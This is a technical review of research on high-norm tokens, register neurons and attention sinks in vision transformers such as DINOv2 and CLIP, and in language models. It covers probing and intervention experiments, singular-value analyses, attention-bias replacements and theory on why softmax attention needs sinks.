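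In a more informative experiment, they subtracted the context-dependent features from the tokens and trained new probes on what was left. ImageNet accuracy didn't fall in any of the three models, and in ViT-B/16 it rose from 74.82% to 75.54%. Subtracting the other, more local features instead lowered that model's accuracy to 64.86%. A linear probe on the patch tokens evidently doesn't need the context-dependent features to classify an image. Ro and colleagues note that these features may still contain useful information that is harder for a linear classifier to use when mixed with the rest. In the largest of the three models, which takes bigger images, removing the local features raised accuracy too, from 80.69% to 82.89%, so the context-dependent features left in that model identify the class very well.

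*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) gives a more sceptical account. It reports that the features of high-norm tokens in DINOv2 mostly represent background and texture, and calls the tokens a "texture sink". Setting the five most active features to zero reduced the similarity of the model's representations to the original ones by only 0.31%.

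This is weak evidence about high-norm tokens. Varma and colleagues used the top 2.37% of tokens by norm in layer 8 of DINOv2 Small. That share was borrowed from the giant model, so in the small model these may well be ordinary tokens. They also acknowledge that their results are limited to that layer and model size.

The feature labels are also hard to interpret. A vision-language model produced each label by describing the image patches beneath the tokens that activated the feature most. If a token has dropped the content of its own patch, that patch reveals little about what the token holds beyond its location. High-norm tokens occur mostly on plain background, so this method would produce labels like "background texture" even for a token that holds a lot of information about the object.

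### What a probe can't show

A successful probe of a high-norm token doesn't show that the network itself extracts the same information. The probe is a separate classifier trained to extract it, and the network's later layers may have no weights that do the same.

When Darcet and colleagues ran the object-finding method LOST on OpenCLIP, the high-norm tokens showed up as spots in the maps computed from keys and queries but not in the map computed from values. They suggest that these tokens lie in the null space of the value projection, the set of directions that the projection maps to zero. If so, an attention head can attend strongly to a high-norm token and copy almost nothing from it. Their evidence is a visual comparison of maps, which doesn't rule out that a smaller, image-specific part of the token still gets through.

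A failed probe is ambiguous as well. The information may be gone, or it may be there in a form that isn't linear.

Finding out what the network uses requires changing the tokens and measuring the effect on the output. Jiang and colleagues did this in OpenCLIP Base by switching off the few neurons that produce the high norms. The model's accuracy at matching ImageNet images to class names, without extra training, dropped by about 20%, so it depends on having high-norm tokens somewhere. But they found that an attention bias, an extra key and value in the attention heads that are the same for every image, can replace these tokens. Later layers in this model therefore seem to need a high-norm token mainly as something to attend to, even though a probe can read the image's class from it.

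## Which parts of the network create high-norm tokens?

Jiang and colleagues found the few neurons they switched off in OpenCLIP Base by searching for where the high norms first arise.

The highest patch norm jumps at the MLP block in layer 6 of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and in layer 17 of DINOv2 Large. These norms were measured after every attention and MLP block and averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. In both models, the highest attention weight from the [CLS] token to any single patch rises just after the jump. This order suggests that the MLP first raises a token's norm and that attention then concentrates on that token.

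### A handful of neurons

The output of an MLP block is a sum with one term for each neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = b + \sum_n a_n(x)\, w_n.$$

Here $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ for the token $x$, $w_n$ is the neuron's output weight vector, with $D$ coordinates, and $b$ is a constant vector. Only the activations change between tokens and images. A sudden jump in length therefore needs large activations, long output weight vectors, or many output weight vectors that point the same way.

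Jiang and colleagues compared neuron activations in layer 6 of OpenCLIP on two patches per image, the one with the highest norm and a random ordinary one. On the high-norm patch, most of the 3,072 neurons were close to zero, while fewer than 10 had consistently high activations across images. In layer 17 of DINOv2 Large, fewer than 25 neurons had consistently high activations on the high-norm patch, but the contrast is less clear because a few neurons also dominate on ordinary patches.

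They then mapped the activations of three such neurons in each model over whole images. The neurons were active on all the high-norm patches, not just the one with the highest norm, and on few other patches. High-norm patches lie in different places in different images, so these neurons can't simply be responding to a fixed position in the grid.

### The search for register neurons

To find such neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues wrote a short algorithm:

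1. For each image $i$, find the set $O_i$ of patches whose norm is above a cutoff.
2. For each neuron $n$ in each layer $\ell$ up to a chosen last layer, average its activation over the patches in $O_i$.
3. Average the result over all $M$ images, which gives
$$\bar a_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|O_i|} \sum_{p \in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(i,p).$$
4. Return the $k$ neurons with the highest averages. These are the register neurons.

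| Model | Norm cutoff | Last layer searched | Neurons returned ($k$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 75 | 5 | 10 |
| DINOv2 Large | 150 | 17 | 45 |

In OpenCLIP, the search covers layers 0 to 5 and the norm jumps in layer 6, so the ten neurons it finds, out of 18,432, are not the ones that add the large norm. But their activation maps already match the final norm map, and changing their activations in turn changes the activations in layer 6. The location of the high-norm tokens is therefore at least partly determined before any token has an unusually large norm. In DINOv2 Large, the search includes the layer where the norm jumps.

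One weakness of the ranking is that it uses only the activation at high-norm patches. A neuron that is highly active on every patch would also score well, and one with a moderate activation but very long output weights could be missed. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, also object that the method depends on settings for each architecture and on layers chosen by hand.

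Their alternative scores each module of the network, such as a key projection or half of an MLP, without a norm cutoff. If $W$ is the module's weight matrix and $z$ its actual input, the score is

$$\frac{\|Wz\|}{\|W\tilde z\|},$$

where $\tilde z$ is a random vector as long as $z$. A score near 1 means that the module treats real inputs like random ones, and a high score means that it amplifies them far more. Hong and colleagues take the layers with the highest scores, typically three to five, and look for high-norm tokens and active neurons around them. This removes the manual choice of layers, though the method still has settings for the number of layers, tokens and neurons.

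### Moving a high-norm token

A neuron that is active wherever a high-norm token appears might cause the high norm or be a by-product of it. Jiang and colleagues tested this by changing the activations while the model processed an image. For each register neuron, they found its highest activation on any token, copied that value to a randomly chosen patch, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

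Suppose a register neuron has activations of 0, 12, 1 and 0 on four patches. To move the high norm to the fourth patch, the procedure changes them to 0, 0, 0 and 12. It does the same with every other register neuron, and the rest of the network runs as usual.

The chosen patch had a high norm and received strong [CLS] attention in the last layer, while the other patches had low norms and received little attention. The method worked in both OpenCLIP and DINOv2 Large. By choosing several patches, Jiang and colleagues could arrange the high-norm tokens in a pattern such as a heart. They could also move the activations to an extra token outside the image.

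This experiment is strong evidence that the register neurons determine where high-norm tokens appear. The chosen patches were random, so it also shows that the rest of the process doesn't require a plain patch. High-norm tokens usually appear in plain background, which must be due to whatever activates the register neurons. However, the intervention changes all 10 or 45 neurons at once, so some may contribute little.

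### Why random neurons don't work

To test whether the effect depends on which neurons are changed, Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment in OpenCLIP with random neurons. They used as many in each layer as there were register neurons and copied each one's highest activation to the chosen patch. The patch didn't take on the high norm.

Random neurons may have lower activations than register neurons, so a second control set each one to the highest activation of the corresponding register neuron. The norm of the chosen patch stayed low. High activation alone is therefore not enough, and the difference must lie in the output weights $w_n$, which determine what a neuron adds to the token.

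In four register neurons in layer 5, these weights were large at certain coordinates, such as 408 and 579, that recurred across neurons. Random neurons did not show this pattern. High-norm tokens also have a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest, an effect known as massive activations.

When neurons write to the same coordinates, their contributions can add up to a larger norm. If ten neurons each add a vector of length 30, the sum has length 300 when all ten point the same way, but only about 95 when they are at right angles to one another. Later layers can also respond to a consistent change in a few coordinates. This second effect must matter in OpenCLIP, because the edited neurons are in layers 0 to 5 and the norm doesn't jump until layer 6.

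### Hiding text under high-norm tokens

Jiang and colleagues also used the intervention to test what happens to a patch's own content. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a written word changes how the model classifies an image. For example, a photograph of a dog with the word "car" on it may match the label "car" better than "dog".

They used RTA-100, a dataset of about 1,000 images with misleading text written over an object from one of 100 classes. A text-recognition program located the largest area of text in each image, and they moved the high-norm tokens onto the patches there. They checked whether CLIP's summary of the image was closer to the true label or to the misleading one. For comparison, they covered the text in the original image with the area's average colour.

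| Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 50.5% |
| Text covered in the image | 7.6% |
| High-norm tokens moved onto the text | 7.5% |

Moving the high-norm tokens worked as well as covering the text, but changed only about 0.02% of the neurons, while covering the text changed about 10% of the image. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the content of these patches is lost from the computation and doesn't move to other tokens, where it could still have affected the classification.

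The earlier probes compared different patches, and high-norm tokens usually appear on plain patches that have little content. In this experiment, the patches contained a word that affected the output, and the word's influence nearly disappeared when the same patches became high-norm tokens.

But "lost" could mean either that the token no longer contains the word or that it contains the word in a form the later layers don't use. Layer normalization makes the second explanation plausible. Suppose that a token's content has length 50 and the register neurons add a vector of length 500 at right angles to it. Layer normalization then divides the whole token by a number about ten times as large as before, so the content enters the next block at about a tenth of its usual strength. A linear probe for the text, trained on the moved high-norm tokens, could help distinguish the two explanations.

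Another control would be to move the same number of high-norm tokens to patches away from the text. If the attack success rate stayed near 50%, that would show that the intervention doesn't make CLIP less sensitive to text in general.

### Predicting the direction from the weights

A year earlier, in the SINDER paper, Wang and colleagues used only the weights of the giant DINOv2 model to predict the direction that its high-norm tokens share.

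They used the singular value decomposition. The input direction that a matrix $M$ stretches the most is its leading right singular vector. An input in that direction comes out along the leading left singular vector, with its length multiplied by the leading singular value.

A transformer layer isn't a matrix, so they first approximated each layer by one. They assumed that the model receives a single token, which makes the steps manageable:

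- **Attention.** With one token, the softmax has only one weight, which is 1. The queries and keys drop out, and only the value and output matrices are left.
- **Layer normalization.** Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are linear operations. Wang and colleagues ignored the division by the standard deviation.
- **MLP.** They passed 100,000 random inputs through the non-linear part and fitted the matrix that best reproduced its outputs, by least squares.

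This turns the attention block into $Ax + b$ and the MLP block into $Cx + d$. With the residual connections, the whole layer becomes

$$\mathrm{Layer}(x) \approx Ex + f, \qquad E = (I + C)(I + A),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For the effect of all layers from 0 to $i$, they multiplied the matrices to get $G_i = E_i E_{i-1} \cdots E_0$. The leading left singular vector of $G_i$ is their prediction for the direction of high-norm tokens at layer $i$.

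To check this prediction, Wang and colleagues averaged the directions of the high-norm tokens in 500 ImageNet images, from layer 15 onwards. After layer 20, the direction predicted from $G_i$ was very close to this average. Even the attention part of a single layer, $I + A$, gave a direction within 40 degrees of the average after layer 19. That is much closer than chance, because the tokens have over a thousand coordinates, and two random directions in such a space are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle.

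Wang and colleagues also capped the singular values of every linear layer, trying caps of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.3. As the cap fell, there were fewer high-norm tokens and their norms shrank, so large singular values seem to help create them. But when the cap was too low, the other tokens appeared to lose their meaning as well. Because this test changes the whole network, it can't show which layers are responsible. Wang and colleagues then developed a more selective repair that fine-tunes the singular values.

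### Repeated multiplication in two dimensions

Wang and colleagues took their intuition from the power method, a way to find a matrix's dominant direction by multiplying a vector by the matrix again and again. Take the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It stretches vectors along $(1,1)$ by a factor of 1.5 and leaves vectors along $(1,-1)$ unchanged. The leading left singular vector therefore points along $(1,1)$. Two vectors that start at right angles develop as follows:

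| Multiplications | Starting from $(1,0)$ | Starting from $(0,1)$ | Angle between them | Length of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° | 1 |
| 1 | (1.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 1.25) | 67° | 1.3 |
| 5 | (4.30, 3.30) | (3.30, 4.30) | 15° | 5.4 |
| 10 | (29.3, 28.3) | (28.3, 29.3) | 2° | 41 |

After ten steps, both vectors are long and point in almost the same direction, although they started out unrelated. High-norm tokens from very different images could come to share a direction in the same way.

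In other respects the example is a poor model of a transformer. Its vectors grow by a nearly constant factor at each step, whereas layer normalization in a transformer keeps the size of each update from scaling with the token's length. A more serious difference is that every vector in the example becomes long unless it lies exactly along $(1,-1)$, while about 98% of tokens in the giant DINOv2 don't become high-norm. The linear approximation predicts the direction of tokens that grow, but which tokens grow must depend on something non-linear or on the interaction between tokens.

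### How the two accounts fit together

The register neurons could supply this missing selection. Take an MLP with only three neurons, whose output weights are

$$w_1 = (10, 1), \qquad w_2 = (10, -1), \qquad w_3 = (0, 1).$$

The matrix with these three columns has singular values of about 14.1 and 1.7, and its leading left singular vector is $(1, 0)$, the coordinate that the first two neurons share. If both have an activation of 1 on a patch, that patch's token gains $(20, 0)$. If only the third neuron is active, also at 1, the token gains $(0, 1)$. The output weights fix the leading direction for all images, and the activations determine which patches' tokens move along it.

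If real networks work this way, Wang and colleagues explained the direction of high-norm tokens and Jiang and colleagues explained their location. The large weights in coordinates 408 and 579 are consistent with this, since neurons whose output weights are large in the same coordinates tend to give the output matrix a large singular value. But the two papers studied different models. One could test the connection directly by finding the register neurons of the giant DINOv2 and measuring the angle between their output weights and the predicted direction.

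The papers also differ on how the norm grows. Jiang and colleagues found a jump in one layer, while SINDER describes a gradual rise over many layers in DINOv2. Both could be right, because Jiang and colleagues measured the large DINOv2 model and SINDER measured the giant one. Even in the large model, later layers may still add to the norm after the jump in one MLP.

The same team later warned in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) that the combined matrix $G_i$ can be misleading on this point, because a high-norm token keeps its direction through the residual connection even if later layers hardly change it. A good match between $G_{30}$ and the tokens at layer 30 is therefore no evidence that layer 30 contributes. The single-layer match within 40 degrees is better evidence that the later layers of the giant DINOv2 push tokens in this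 direction.

The 2025 paper also proposes that a token's norm in a language model rises sharply when the token has a large component along the leading *right* singular vector of one MLP. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP of layer 2 raises the average norm of the first token in a text from 3.49 to 932.25. Just before that MLP, the component along the right singular vector is about 1.5 for a word in first position and much smaller for the same word in second position. Removing this component eliminated the high-norm tokens, but the model then produced random text.

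The team tested the trigger only on language models. Hong and colleagues use a module score that is high when real inputs lie along directions that a module stretches strongly, and they report that it peaks around the layers where high-norm tokens become prominent. This gives indirect support for something similar in vision, but they don't say whether the high-norm tokens themselves produce the peak. The score would also rise if all tokens had a large component along such a direction.

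### What marks a patch?

Neither account explains why the register neurons are active on one patch of sky and not on the next. The corresponding step is better understood in language models. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found that the first attention layer moves the first token of a text into a region separate from all later tokens. In LLaMA2, a single neuron separates the two groups perfectly. A neuron in a later MLP then responds to tokens in that region and adds the large values.

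In models with causal attention, the first token is easy to distinguish because it can attend only to itself, while every later token can also attend to earlier ones. Patches in a vision transformer don't differ in this way, since each one can attend to all the others. Plain pixels aren't enough to identify which patches become high-norm tokens either, since only a few of the many plain patches in a clear sky do.

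Selecting a few of many similar patches to become high-norm tokens requires information about the other patches, and only attention can provide it, because the MLP processes each token separately. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the relevant attention blocks are probably in layers 0 to 5, since the activations of the register neurons there already match the final locations of the high-norm tokens. Jiang and colleagues studied only neurons, and they acknowledge that attention layers or position embeddings may also contribute.

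High-norm tokens may arise from competition between patches. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) hid high-norm tokens in the large CLIP model one at a time, masking each from attention starting at layer 9. They then ran the model to layer 13 and looked for patches that received more attention from the [CLS] token than [CLS] gave to itself. An image normally has two or three high-norm tokens in this model. When one was hidden, another patch developed a high norm and received strong attention in its place. These substitutes appeared in a roughly fixed order.

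The model thus has more candidates than it normally uses. Lu and colleagues argue that candidates suppress one another through attention, so a patch that could become a high-norm token doesn't while stronger candidates are present. This would explain why a large sky has only a few high-norm tokens. It also fits what Ro and colleagues found, that shifting the crop by a single patch can move these tokens several patches away, since a small change could alter which of several similarly strong candidates become high-norm.

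The attention patterns in this model may also partly explain why SINDER's crude single-token approximation predicts the direction so well. In layers 9 and 10, while the high-norm tokens are forming, they attend mostly to themselves and the [CLS] token. They take in little from other patches, so they are closer to the single-token case than ordinary tokens are. However, this evidence comes from CLIP, and Wang and colleagues made their prediction for DINOv2.

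Competition can limit the number of high-norm tokens, but it doesn't explain why plain patches are the strongest candidates. To find out, researchers could examine the register neurons' input weights, which determine which tokens activate them, and trace the matching part of a token back to the attention heads that wrote it. Switching off those heads should then change which patches become high-norm tokens. Varma and colleagues say that the circuit that routes information into these tokens has not been identified, nor has the point in training at which it develops.

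## Are high-norm tokens the same thing as attention sinks in language models?

High-norm patch tokens usually act as attention sinks, but the terms are not synonyms. A high-norm token is one whose vector is long, while an attention sink is one that many queries attend to strongly although its content is of little use to them. Lu and colleagues found that high-norm tokens attract a large share of attention from all tokens, not only from [CLS], and that this share rises steeply in the layers where the tokens form. It is harder to tell whether they do the same job as the sinks in language models, and most of the evidence on this comes from experiments that replace the tokens with something simpler.

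### Attention to the first token

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across sinks while trying to save memory. A language model that writes a long text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and the obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. They tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

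| Tokens kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

In Llama-2-7B, every layer after the second attends heavily to the first token. If that token holds 90% of a head's attention weight and the cache drops it, the softmax multiplies every remaining weight by ten. Replacing the original words at the start of the text with line breaks works almost as well as keeping them, so the model needs some token there, but its content matters little.

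Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax, which makes a head put its attention weight somewhere even when no token matches its query well. The first tokens are convenient for this because every later token can attend to them. To test whether one dedicated token would be enough, they trained a small 160-million-parameter model with a learned placeholder at the start of every text. This model reached its best perplexity with only the placeholder and the recent tokens, while the standard model needed more than one initial token. The placeholder closely resembles a register token, and the two were proposed in the same month.

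### Massive activations as fixed biases

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, examined the activations of the tokens that attract this attention. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence gives about 40,000 activations per layer (one per token and coordinate), and at most four are enormous. The largest is around 2,000, and the median is about 0.2. These massive activations always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

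Sun and colleagues then changed the massive activations in the layer where these first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. To test whether the model needs the activations at all, they set them to zero. LLaMA2-7B's mean accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and its perplexity became infinite. Accuracy was 68.94% when they instead set the activations to their average over many texts, which tests whether the values need to vary. They conclude that massive activations work as fixed biases, constants that the model needs but that don't depend on the input.

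Normalization helps explain how a few coordinates can have this effect. They almost entirely determine the number that the token is divided by, so the division shrinks all the other coordinates to nearly zero. The token then enters the attention block as nearly the same vector in every text, which makes its key and value nearly constant too. Sun and colleagues confirmed that what these tokens add to other tokens is almost identical across positions and texts.

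Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the two tests on many more language models. Replacing the massive activations with their averages was harmless in nearly all of them, but the effect of setting them to zero varied greatly. With zeros, perplexity on the WikiText test set rose from 5.13 to 8,977 for LLaMA-2-7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. So the values are constant in nearly all these models, but some models perform almost as well without them.

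### A bias with its own key

If a sink token only supplies a constant, a model shouldn't need to use a real token for it. Sun and colleagues therefore gave each attention head one extra key $k'$ and one extra value $v'$, which are learned and the same for every input:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;k',v') = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[\,K^\top \;\; k'\,]}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}.$$

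For a single query, let $a'$ be the weight that falls on the extra key, and let $o_0$ be the output that the head would have had without it. The formula then simplifies to

$$o = (1-a')\,o_0 + a'\,v'.$$

The extra pair shrinks the head's ordinary output and adds a multiple of a fixed vector. This is usually called an attention bias, but its effect isn't constant, because $a'$ depends on the query.

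Sun and colleagues trained three small GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with Xiao and colleagues' placeholder token, and one with attention biases. All three performed equally well, but only the model with attention biases had no massive activations. Most of its attention went instead to the extra keys that the biases add.

Simpler versions did not remove the massive activations. One set both $k'$ and $v'$ to zero. The extra key then has a score of 0 for every query, so a head can send most of its weight there only by pushing all its other scores well below zero. Another added a learned vector to the head's output, which gives the head no way to shrink $o_0$. These failures suggest that the model needs to control how much weight goes to the sink, though tests on a small GPT-2 are limited evidence. Owen and colleagues later found that attention biases don't remove massive activations in every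 architecture.

### The same tests in vision

Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2. As in language models, there were very few (fewer than four in an image), and they occurred in fixed coordinates. They sat on different patches in different images. The large MAE model had none, although one of its coordinates was large for every token.

Setting CLIP's two largest activations to zero in layer 13, where they first appear, substantially lowered its accuracy at matching ImageNet images to class names, but setting them to their averages hardly changed it. This resembles the language-model result, but it's a narrow test of what the high-norm tokens do because it fixes two coordinates and leaves about a thousand others free to vary with the image. If a token carries global information in those other coordinates, as Lappe and Giese found for registers,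 the intervention doesn't remove it.

The register test is much stronger. In DINOv2 models trained with four registers, Sun and colleagues replaced each register's whole vector after every layer with its average over 10,000 training images, so the registers couldn't carry any information about the image.

| DINOv2 with registers, ImageNet accuracy | Small | Base | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
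| Original | 81.9 | 84.8 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| Registers fixed at their averages | 81.7 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 87.0 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that registers act as fixed biases, contrary to Darcet and colleagues' idea that they collect global information. The result for the giant model is the most convincing evidence for this. Its massive activations are all on a single register, which receives most of the [CLS] token's attention in the last layer, so the model is clearly attending to something that a constant could replace. The result for the Small model may be weaker evidence, because DINOv2 Small has no massive activations even without registers. Its registers might be unused, and fixing an unused token would also do no harm. The same applies to a further test on MAE, where fixing the one extra token left accuracy unchanged at all three sizes.

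All these registers were learned in training. Jiang and colleagues ran the corresponding test on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, which was trained without registers. They first added an untrained token, called a test-time register, to the finished model and moved the activations of the register neurons into it. For each attention head, they averaged this token's key and value over 1,000 images and used the averages as $k'$ and $v'$. Then they removed the token, switched off the register neurons and ran the model with that head's fixed $k'$ and $v'$ in each head.

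| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.3% |
| Register neurons switched off | 55.6% |
| Register neurons switched off, attention bias added | 71.3% |

The attention bias recovers the whole loss, and no high-norm tokens remain in any layer. A constant key and value can't store anything about an image, so this classifier needs the sink but not any information the sink might hold.

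Both experiments measure classification, which depends on a summary of the whole image. The [CLS] token can gather global information directly from the patches, so accuracy might not drop if no other token holds a second copy. Neither paper reports segmentation or depth estimation with fixed registers or attention biases. Those tasks could be more sensitive, because when the prediction for a patch depends on the type of scene, the patch token has to get that information from another token.

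### One register or several

If a register mainly supplies a constant, one should work nearly as well as several. Jiang and colleagues tested this in DINOv2 Large by splitting the register neurons' activations among two to five test-time registers. In the last attention layer, they compared what these registers added to the other tokens with what a single register added. The cosine similarity was 0.998 with two registers and 0.985 with five.

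The match was weaker with four trained registers. Jiang and colleagues replaced them with one synthetic token, taking the largest-magnitude value among the four for each coordinate. This token's contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with the four registers' combined contribution. They infer that trained registers mainly hold large activations but may also do something else.

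We can't tell from the cosine similarity of 0.834 how much else is involved. Taking the largest value in each coordinate is a crude way to merge four vectors, and a token fitted to reproduce their joint effect might come much closer. But cosine similarity can overstate the agreement here, as it did for the tokens themselves.

### A head that adds nothing

Xiao and colleagues' explanation suggests an even simpler role for a sink. If its value vector is close to zero, attending to it adds almost nothing to the output, which researchers call a "no-op".

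Suppose a patch token is $(30, 40)$, with a length of 50, and that a head would add $o_0 = (4, 3)$ to it if it attended only to ordinary patches. Now let the head put a weight of 0.9 on a sink whose value is $(0.1, -0.1)$. The output is

$$0.1 \times (4, 3) + 0.9 \times (0.1, -0.1) = (0.49, 0.21),$$

and the token becomes $(30.49, 40.21)$. It has moved by about 1% of its length instead of 10%, so the residual stream is almost unchanged.

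The same head can illustrate the other two explanations of what a sink does. In the table, the weight on the sink is always 0.9, $o_0$ is $(4, 3)$ for both images, and only the sink's value differs.

| Role of the sink | Sink's value, image A | Sink's value, image B | Head's output, A | Head's output, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.49, 0.21) | (0.49, 0.21) |
| Fixed bias | (−3, 4) | (−3, 4) | (−2.3, 3.9) | (−2.3, 3.9) |
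| Memory | (−3, 4) | (5, 0) | (−2.3, 3.9) | (4.9, 0.3) |

The attention weights are identical in all six cases, so an attention map can't show which one applies. A no-op is a fixed bias whose $v'$ is close to zero. Distinguishing a fixed bias from memory requires comparing images, because the two look the same on any one image.

OpenCLIP's high-norm tokens seem to fit the no-op account, since Darcet and colleagues' maps suggested these tokens lie in the null space of the value projection. Jiang and colleagues made similar maps and found that the unmodified model's values already filter out much of the background noise. This could explain why their test-time register hardly improved LOST's object detection in OpenCLIP but helped a great deal in DINOv2.

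The attention-bias experiment allows a more direct test than comparing maps because it produces a $v'$ for every head. One could compare the lengths of these vectors with those of ordinary values, or set them all to zero and keep only the keys. If accuracy stayed at 71.3% with the vectors set to zero, the sinks in this model would be no-ops for classification. Jiang and colleagues report neither test.

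Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, did measure the values, though mainly in DINOv2. They first proved that a no-op with a strong sink requires a small value. Let the sink's weight be at least $1-\epsilon$, the head's output be no longer than $\delta$ and no value be longer than $V_{\max}$. The other tokens together contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, so the sink contributes at most $\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}$, and its value $v_s$ satisfies

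$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

If the sink gets an attention weight of 0.9, no value vector is longer than 5, and the output is no longer than 0.5, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 1.1.

Fesser and colleagues then sorted the sinks in the giant DINOv2 by the length of the sink's value vector relative to ordinary values, and by the stable rank of the head's output, which is 1 when the head adds a multiple of the same vector to every token. The sinks formed two groups. One, mostly in early and middle layers, had values less than a fifth as long as normal, as the no-op account predicts. The other, mostly in deeper layers, had values of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank close to 1. The researchers call this second role "broadcast", because the sink sends the same vector to all the other tokens.

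The depth of the two groups matters because the main sink in early layers is the [CLS] token, and patches take over only later. Many of the no-op sinks in this model may therefore be [CLS] tokens, while the high-norm patches may mostly broadcast. If so, the null-space observation from OpenCLIP doesn't apply to the model with the most prominent high-norm tokens. When registers are added, they take most of the attention that used to go to patches and [CLS]. Most of the resulting sinks have short value vectors, but a smaller group still broadcasts.

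To check that the groups differ in function, Fesser and colleagues changed the sinks and measured the effect on the patch tokens in the last layer. In the no-op group, setting the sink's value to zero had little effect. Giving the sink an ordinary value was disruptive, and so was blocking attention to it, because the attention weight then has to go to tokens whose values aren't close to zero. In the broadcast group, removing the sink's contribution changed the patch tokens. Replacing its value with another sink's value did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary one.

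That last comparison suggests that much of a broadcast is the same from sink to sink, which would make it closer to a fixed bias than to a memory. The term "broadcast" doesn't settle which it is, because a stable rank of 1 means only that all tokens in an image receive the same vector, as they would in either case.

### Does softmax make a sink necessary?

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax transformers need sinks to solve one artificial task, so a better training method could not remove them in that case.

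The input begins with a start token that has no content, followed by tokens with random content, one of which is marked as the trigger. At the trigger's position, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token. At every other position it must output zero. Ran-Milo modelled the task on heads in real language models, such as one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. The theorem applies to a single softmax attention layer. As the layer's worst-case error goes to zero, its weight on the start token must approach 1 at every position except the trigger's, with probability as close to 1 as one likes.

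An example is a sequence of three tokens (the start token, a content token $z$ and the trigger $t$) in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones.

1. At the first position the model sees only the start token and must output zero, so the start token's value must be zero.
2. At the second position it must again output zero. Either the weight on $z$ is close to zero, or the value of $z$ is.
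3. At the third position it must output $(z+t)/2$. It can't do this if the value of $z$ is close to zero, because $z$ would then leave no trace in the output.

So the weight on $z$ at the second position must be close to zero, and the start token must receive the rest. Ran-Milo also proved that the sink is unnecessary if the attention weights don't have to sum to one. A single layer with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't normalize the rest, solves the task perfectly and gives the start token no weight. As predicted, trained softmax models developed strong sinks on sequences of 16 tokens, and trained ReLU models solved the task without any.

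The proof covers only one kind of task and only models made entirely of attention layers. For models with more than one layer, it guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position, and some heads in Ran-Milo's deeper softmax models had no sink. The proof also relies on causal attention and a start token that is always present.

The theorem is at most suggestive for vision transformers. Their heads may well perform similar tasks, such as responding to one kind of patch and otherwise outputting nothing. But a vision transformer already has a token in every image, [CLS], so the theorem doesn't explain why the sink would be a patch. It also doesn't cover norms. DINOv2 Small and Base use softmax attention and have no high-norm tokens, so softmax alone can't cause them.

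### Memory, fixed bias or unneeded attention

Darcet and colleagues interpret high-norm tokens as a memory in which the model reuses uninformative patches to store global information and retrieve it later. This interpretation best fits the linear probe results and also explains why the tokens lose their own content. But replacing registers with their averages doesn't make the model's classifications worse, as it should if they depended on what these tokens store.

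A weaker version of the memory explanation may still be true, in which high-norm tokens hold information about the image that classification doesn't need. That information could even be a by-product of how the tokens form. In CLIP, they attend mostly to themselves and to [CLS] while forming. If they copy the image summary from [CLS], a probe could easily classify the image from them, even if no later attention head reads them. Nobody has shown that DINOv2's high-norm tokens get their information this way, but it would reconcile the probe results with the replacement tests.

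The fixed-bias explanation accounts for those tests most directly, and also for the nearly constant direction of high-norm tokens and the small effect of using more than one test-time register. It doesn't predict the information that the probes find, or explain by itself why a model would need such a bias. The idea of unneeded attention helps explain the need: if a head can't output zero, its attention weight must go somewhere even when no update is useful. This idea also explains why many sinks have short value vectors, and why cutting off attention to a sink can be worse than erasing its value. But unneeded attention doesn't explain the deeper sinks in the giant DINOv2, whose value vectors are of ordinary length and affect the patch tokens.

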